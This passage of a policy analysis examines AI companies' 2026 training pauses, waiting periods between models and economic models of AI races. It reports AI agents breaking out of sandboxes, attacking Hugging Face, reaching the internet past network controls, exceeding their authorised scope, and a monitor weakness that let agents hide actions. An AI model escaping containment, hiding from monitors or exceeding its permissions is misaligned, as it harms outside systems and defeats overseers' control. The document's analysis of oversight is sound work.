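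This is a good reason to start with the maintainers of widely used software, but it weakens as the restriction continues. A hospital that runs its own old software gets little protection from a repair to somebody else's, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need access to the most advanced tools. The reply also justifies access only for security work, not a bank's use of the unreleased model for anything else. Anthropic addressed part of the problem on 6 October by introducing three levels of access that security teams could apply for. Small organisations no longer need an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

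*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" could decide who gets early access. The board could include people a company might overlook, and it could protect critical testers, who might otherwise hold back bad results for fear of losing access. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. The board would have to choose quickly, though. If it took two months to approve an organisation and the follower lag was four months, that organisation would lose half its possible head start.

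## Pausing training and waiting between models at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their strongest models in 2026 but kept training new ones. In the second half of the year, both also paused some training. In 2023, more than 30,000 people had asked every AI developer for a similar pause, and none had agreed.

### The open letter of March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and governments were asked to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write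 shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Elon Musk.

Few of the signatories could train a model like GPT-4, whereas the scientists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 were pausing their own research. The companies able to train such models had made no agreement to stop, so each could expect its rivals to carry on if it stopped alone. The signatories wanted everyone to stop together for this reason, but they had no way to make that happen. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were over.

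The proposed limit was also hard to apply. Developers had no agreed measure of a model's power, so a company could have said that its next model was cheaper, or better at coding, but not more powerful than GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where developers should pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI was therefore already doing part of what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons and without promising anything. Pausing pretraining changes little for a developer that had no run planned, so outsiders need to know the earlier schedule to judge whether the company has given anything up.

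OpenAI also objected to stopping on principle. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the company published a month before the letter, said it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing highly capable AI forever. OpenAI preferred to release successively stronger systems, learn from how people used them and give society time to adapt. This was an argument against a permanent halt, but the signatories had asked for a six-month pause. They quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point" and replied that the point had come.

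### Seven limits in one year

The pauses of 2026 covered less than the letter had proposed, and none of them depended on other companies stopping too.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | None published beforehand |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour |
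| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | None reported |
| Anthropic | Its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | None reported |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January, or longer | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety work |
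| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No fixed period | Better detection of misuse |

Nobody outside either company is known to have checked that the work stopped or that the company met its own condition before resuming. The table omits Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June because the US government ordered the suspension.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI first restricted the use of one of its models, which could keep working towards a goal for a long time. OpenAI explained on 20 July that earlier models gave up at the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs code, but this one often looked for a way out. The company paused its staff's access to the model because its tests had missed such failures.

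In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI stopped all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could restart. OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, which had already ended. Neither this post nor the follow-up on 1 September gave the dates of the pause.

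*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on customer products. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered evidence that its models behaved as intended.

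It is unclear what triggered the two-week pause. OpenAI's post cited both the attack and the evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The trigger matters because OpenAI's framework already required the company to slow its work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pause went further than this requirement by also covering training for other models, but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

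OpenAI reported on 1 September that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It had not said in advance what test result would be good enough, and it judged the result itself. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The large run was for later versions of Astra, so holding it back delayed those versions, not the one OpenAI was about to sell.

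OpenAI also introduced a stop condition meant to take effect within an hour. Automated monitors watch reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

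According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said in mid-September that OpenAI staff now also write a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run that the company expects to make a model considerably more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that the run is safe enough to begin. This practice lets a company consider whether to stop before it sees an alarming result.

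### Eleven days in September

The rule about alerts did not work as intended on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Staff had expected the run to stop automatically and were confused when it did not. Tests of a stop condition should therefore check that the run stops, as well as that the alert is sent.

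OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, a much wider halt than the one in August. It set no end date. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company acknowledged that the agents got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its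 monitors.

Researchers had given the agents code and hints, so this was a harder test of the defences than an attempt by an unaided model. But the word "trivially" does not rule out routes that an agent could find with more effort. Exame reports that OpenAI accepted that future models might discover other gaps, and notes that the company itself judged the protections to be good enough.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that the day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched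 every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so their review is no evidence that the September repairs worked.

While training was still paused, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision of 28 September to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters reported that the company had planned a public release in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Halting the release was a stronger step than delaying a launch by a few days to add a filter, because the problem was in the model's own behaviour. The reports give no score that GPT-6.1 Astra would have to reach before release, so if OpenAI did release it, outsiders could not tell whether the company had fixed the model or lowered its standard.

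### Anthropic's delays

On 5 June, Anthropic called for frontier developers to coordinate a slowdown but did not pause alone, according to The Next Web. Anthropic released Fable 5 four days later. In August, after finding that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, so a developer can close the riskiest ones and keep training the model in the others.

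On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

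Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety and security work. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that dozens of specialists had moved in recent months and more than 100 others were following. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, since one flaw that exposes a model's weights could matter more than thousands of minor ones. Anthropic was also building isolated computing systems to protect the weights from theft, and replacing some outside suppliers' software with its own.

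Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, so the next model will probably be less than six weeks late. It is also hard to know how much of the delay was voluntary. A company moving to new computing systems might have needed some of those weeks anyway, and Anthropic had not published its November schedule beforehand.

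Under the exit condition, Anthropic will begin pretraining in January unless it decides that its progress is inadequate, but it has published no measure of adequate progress. In February 2026, the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so it can also change its mind without breaking its policy.

METR can check the delay better than most outsiders because it has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices since October, with access to internal data and staff. The main finding reported in November, however, was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work.

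Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, the hold on releases will last until the company is better at flagging misuse. The hold does not stop Anthropic from improving what it already sells. Scripps News noted that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. How much the hold restrains Anthropic therefore depends on how large an update must be before the company calls it a new frontier model.

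### A waiting period between models

Anthropic's other new limit concerns what a model may do after training. Developers increasingly use their latest model to help build the next one. If each model speeds up this work, the time between models could shrink until people can't examine one before it has helped build another. Recursive self-improvement means AI building its own successors, and in its full form no human takes part. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but may soon be able to.

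When Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it now waits 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the wait as experimental. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that the company may lengthen it over time, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

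The effect depends on how long a generation of models takes to build. Suppose that a developer needs *T* days to build a new model with the help of the previous one, and has to wait *w* days before using the new model in the same way. Each generation then takes *T* + *w* days instead of *T*, and the pace falls by this fraction:

*w* / (*T* + *w*)

The table compares a developer that needs 120 days per generation with one that needs only 14 because it has automated so much of the work. A 75-day wait is the midpoint of the range Amodei proposes for the law.

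| Days to build | Days of waiting | Generations a year without the wait | Generations a year with it | Fall in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 14 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 120 | 75 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 38% |
| 14 | 14 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 50% |
| 14 | 75 | 26.1 | 4.1 | 84% |

A fixed wait between models slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. This is its main attraction as a limit on recursive self-improvement, because it slows development relatively little while models take months to build, but severely if automation cuts that to days. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

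The wait also limits how many generations a developer can produce in a year. Even if a developer could build a model instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, a 75-day wait not quite five and a 90-day wait four. Anthropic's present 14-day limit would therefore allow more than eight times the pace of the 120-day developer. Even under the 90-day wait, each generation could still be a large advance.

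### When the older model keeps working

These figures are calculated as if capability research stops during the wait, but Anthropic's rule does not require this. The company's researchers can keep using the previous model, whose 14-day wait is over, or work without AI.

Suppose that research goes *s* times faster with the new model than with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, the old model does work that would have taken the new one *w*/*s* days. The wait therefore delays the next generation by only this many days:

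*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets research back by seven days. The 120-day developer then slows by about 6 percent instead of 10. With a 75-day wait, it slows by 24 percent instead of 38.

The advantage of one model over its immediate predecessor is probably smaller than that. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic produced three generations in that year and each contributed equally, each made research about 1.26 times faster. A 14-day wait would then delay the next model by roughly three days, and a 75-day wait by roughly 15. The true delays could be even shorter, because AI was only part of the reason for the faster progress. At present, Anthropic's waiting period is therefore probably more useful as practice than as a way to slow development.

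The ceiling also changes if older models can keep working. A developer that needs 14 days to build a model using its newest one, or 28 days using the one before, could have older models build several new ones during a 75-day wait. The rule still limits how quickly improvements can build on each other. If model A helps to build model B, and B later helps to build C, each step needs its own wait. Such a chain can have at most 26 steps a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however many other models the developer trains at the same time.

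Anthropic also has to define which models advance the frontier, when training is finished, and what counts as safety research rather than capability research. A model slightly weaker than the current leader might not count as advancing the frontier, even if it is unusually good at AI research. The end of training is hard to define because a developer can keep refining a model for months and use the intermediate versions. Safety and capability research can also overlap. OpenAI's alignment work, for example, includes improving reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and better scoring can make the next model both better behaved and more capable.

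Fourteen days might be enough for evaluators to repeat standard tests and look for obvious misbehaviour, if they have the access, staff and computing power to study the model.

### Rivals' releases and the cost of pausing

Other developers released models during each of the main pauses. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, 9to5Mac reported, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, two days into OpenAI's September pause and ten days after Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. Google gave its first partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's pause ended.

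Google kept releasing models quickly in the autumn. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Google said that Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", so Google may also have been near the danger that Anthropic gave as a reason to slow down.

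None of these releases shows that a rival took advantage of a pause. The companies must have started training the models well before the pause, and would probably have released them at about the same time anyway. A pause in training mostly affects the models that come months later. It would be better evidence if OpenAI or Anthropic fell behind with its next generation of models, or if a rival moved a training run forward to take advantage of the pause. It is too early to tell whether either company has fallen behind, and a rival would have little reason to announce that it had changed its training schedule.

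Both companies said pausing was expensive, but neither gave a total. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watches, and this use continues after training resumes. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing power for investigating the July attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a period of concentrated security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

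Idle chips would cost more than the investigation did. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for the training run behind Astra. If 100,000 chips stood unused for 14 days at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the loss would be about $67 million. The actual loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use some of the chips for smaller experiments or for customers. Delaying the next model would probably hurt the company more, and only OpenAI can estimate by how much.

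OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company added that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei likewise wrote that holding models back from staff and customers had led to "costly delays". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. Many things can move a share price in one day, but the rise is at least a reason to doubt that public shareholders will always punish a delay.

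### Are the pauses too short or self-serving?

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged the companies in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in their favour. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sacks and others also argued that slowing down would let foreign adversaries catch up.

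Anthropic's delayed pretraining is the closest any company came to meeting this challenge, since neither an incident nor a law had forced it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the legislation Amodei proposed alongside the delay would let established developers write the rules and shut out newcomers. He may be right about the legislation, but a company doesn't restrict its competitors by delaying its own model. Self-interest is a more plausible motive when a pause requires little sacrifice and helps the company's reputation than when it stops work that the company's own staff need. OpenAI's September pause interrupted internal use as well as training, so it is fairly convincing.

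Other critics think the companies have slowed too little. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slower pace. Reuters points out that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days its chief executive recommends, and sees this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up.

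Altman says that "pacing" never meant stopping. He accepted that it would make progress slower than it could be, and said that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. In an August post quoted by SmarterX, he had written that "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". His answer is a reasonable account of what OpenAI did, but it makes the promise hard to break, because OpenAI could call almost any speed "paced" as long as it can imagine having gone faster.

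Amodei defended the delay more specifically, calling six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 46 percent of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. These figures support his claim that Anthropic gave up something valuable, although its smaller experiments will recover part of it. They don't show whether six weeks is long enough to make the next model safe, which depends on the repairs and tests that remain.

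Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, questions the belief behind the delay and its length. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks careful companies can do this, or why anyone should expect Anthropic to notice if it was wrong and then stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country took part.

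We currently have no practical way to test the question about every country, but Anthropic could answer the question about noticing. Before pretraining begins in January, it could publish which results would make it extend the delay and name someone outside the company to judge them.

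## When rivals have reason to keep a voluntary limit

When Anthropic delayed its next model, Google kept releasing models, and neither company had promised the other anything. How long a limit lasts under such conditions depends on what each developer could gain by racing, what it fears, and how much it can observe of its rivals. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of these races. These mathematical models help to distinguish a developer that will race regardless from one that would slow down if its rivals did, though they can't predict what Google will do next year.

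### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

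A large *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions a little is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end badly. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all settle on *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or on full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

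| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team can then see when cutting corners would help it. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and drops its precautions just far enough to stay ahead.

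Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak, reckless teams. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

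In the model, each team chooses its precautions only once. A team cannot watch a rival slow down and then do the same, so it cannot make a promise about voluntary limits that depends on what others do.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Developers can also break a sensible limit when they are not competing. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want the best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each takes the step if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Some estimates are too high and some too low, but because one person is enough, whether the step is taken depends only on the highest estimate.

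If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose publishing a model's weights would have a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16 percent chance of thinking publication is a good idea.

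| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The group in this example is reckless only because it has many members, none of whom is greedy or biased. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did the damage when he decided that a few would be harmless. He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies is a similar case, if he sincerely believed in the benefits.

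A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by acting only when its estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold, assuming that the true values of possible steps are spread around zero about as widely as the errors. With four developers, each should act only if its estimate is above 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of a harmful publication from 50 percent to 9 percent. But a good step, with a true value of +1, then goes ahead 94 percent of the time instead of almost always.

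Their general "principle of conformity" is that someone in this position should become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, cites their concession that history does not clearly support the principle. This is a fair objection to applying it everywhere, since people who ignored a cautious majority have sometimes been right. The objection is weaker for irreversible steps such as publishing model weights.

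Developers who rely on the same evaluations will tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them may behave more like five independent ones. That lowers the chance of one reckless outlier but raises the chance that all of them are wrong at once.

### Two firms and a moving safety level

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a model that lets two firms react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters happen, so a hazard of 0.2 a year, for example, means about an 18 percent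 chance of a disaster within a year.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate *β* when its rival's capability does. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*, which is positive. The firms discount future profit at rate *r*, which has to be larger than *α* − *β*, or the total discounted profit would be infinite.

Suppose that both firms start exactly at the safety level. If they pace, they both advance at speed *g*, never face any risk, and see their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate *x* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*), so pacing together is worth

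*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race, profit grows faster but a disaster may end it. A constant hazard *λ* has the same effect as extra discounting, so racing together is worth

*R* = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both move at speed *g* instead of full speed. The sacrifice is worthwhile if the hazard they avoid is at least as large. The hazard may rise as capability pulls further ahead of safety, and in that case Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

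With *r* = 0.3, *α* − *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The values below are multiples of the firm's current yearly profit.

| Effective hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Better for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | No difference |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.05, two fully informed firms would agree to race. The public might not want them to, because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. If faster safety work raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoff would fall to 0.04, and the firms would prefer pacing, worth 7.1, to racing, worth 6.7.

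### Would either firm speed up alone?

The table compares what the firms earn if both pace with what they earn if both race. It doesn't tell us whether a firm would keep pacing when it could speed up by itself. For that we need an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, for plans that depend only on the current capabilities and safety level:

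| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of joint payoffs, but it needs a separate argument. If a firm starts level with its rival and races alone, it moves in front and so determines the risk. It faces the same danger as if both were racing and earns at least as much. Each firm can therefore secure at least *R* by racing, whatever the other does, and if *R* is larger than *P*, no plan can keep it pacing.

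The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival never slows down. If the leader drops to speed *g*, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* and gets nothing back. When both firms slow down, each recovers (1 − *g*)*β* because its rival also advances more slowly. The hazard must therefore be higher to justify slowing alone than slowing together.

The upper cutoff depends on *α*, so the figures used so far are not enough to calculate it. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.15, and pacing is the only possible outcome at a hazard of 0.2. If *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the cutoff is 0.3, and the same hazard could lead to either outcome. The joint payoffs are identical in both markets, but firms in the second take much more of their profit from each other, so neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

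A developer can find its own region by asking two questions. The first is whether it would be better off if everyone slowed down. If not, it has no commercial reason to keep a limit that puts it at any disadvantage. If so, the second question is whether it would slow down even if its main rival did not. It needs no promise from anyone if it would, but otherwise it is in the middle region. Many worried developers are probably there, since they complain about the pressure to keep up.

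In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If both expect a race, they will race, even though both would prefer to pace. One way to avoid this is for each firm to pace as long as the other has always paced, and to race forever after any departure. A competitor clause works similarly. It lets a firm out of its limit, but it can also help deter a rival from breaking away, because the rival knows it would gain only a short head start. This works only if the clause depends on what the rival actually does, rather than on suspicion of what it might do.

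Firms can also wait too long to pause. Capability that already exceeds the safety level stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.2 and the other figures from the example, a joint pause is worthwhile for the firms only if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, both firms keep racing, even under the plan that Fudenberg and Koh designed for pacing.

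### Models that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm keeps a model internal at first, so its rival sees its progress only after a lag *L*, when the firm deploys the model.

A firm that secretly races for the whole lag builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't take the lead away. With a constant hazard, the value of breaking the limit in this way is

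*B* = (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The first part is the profit the firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit after the rival has found out. If there is no lag, only the second part remains and *B* equals *R*. A longer lag makes *B* larger, and pacing breaks down once it exceeds *P*.

Taking *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, with *r* and *g* as before, the longest lag at which pacing survives is:

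| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6 months |
| 0.15 | 1.3 years |
| 0.20 | 2.9 years |

If the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 0.3, firms keep pacing however long the lag is, because they are afraid enough to slow down without watching each other. Pacing fails when the hazard is below 0.1, even if the lag is very short. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the hazard is only just high enough to justify pacing.

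In this extension, a hidden model neither earns money nor causes danger until its owner deploys it. This assumption understates the danger of secrecy. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a model that rivals can't yet see may already be a danger to them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator.

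How quickly firms learn of each other's actions also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists in which a firm that stops cannot start again. With perfect visibility, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and respond. If monitoring is very noisy, the news arrives too late, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

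This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because a team that must choose its precautions once can use this information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while firms that keep adjusting their speed can use it to reward restraint and respond to breaches. A developer that wants its limit to last should therefore be more willing to reveal that it has slowed down than to publish exactly how close behind its rivals are.

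### A limit on one laboratory or on all of them

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates what a limit would achieve among three competing laboratories. In the model, each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one laboratory wipes out all three.

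In this scenario, each laboratory at full speed spends half its computing power on capability research. The race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The duration and the chance of catastrophe are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk.

| Limit on capability research, as a share of computing power | Risk if one laboratory keeps it | Risk if all three keep it |
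|---|---|---|
| No limit (50%) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

The lowest limit would be best for the three laboratories jointly. It is almost a complete halt and stretches the race to 69 months. If the laboratories could accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common limit would leave a 47 percent risk.

When one laboratory adopts the near-halt alone, its two rivals slow down from 50 percent to 35 percent, but their slowdown does little to reduce the risk. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if they had ignored the limit, because there would be one fewer dangerous laboratory. The restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the business, rivals could even respond to a modest limit by speeding up.

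Gan traces the racing to two causes. Each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates, and each can take the prize from the others by arriving first. Acting jointly, the laboratories would accept a month's delay if it cut the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a laboratory deciding alone would require a cut of 8.3 points. Ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the required cut to 0.75 points, and competition for the prize adds the other 7.5.

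The prize's share of the total risk is less clear. Removing the prize would close 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common limit, but only 39 percent if the laboratories already counted the whole danger of their own research. These two figures average 65 percent, and the average falls to 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

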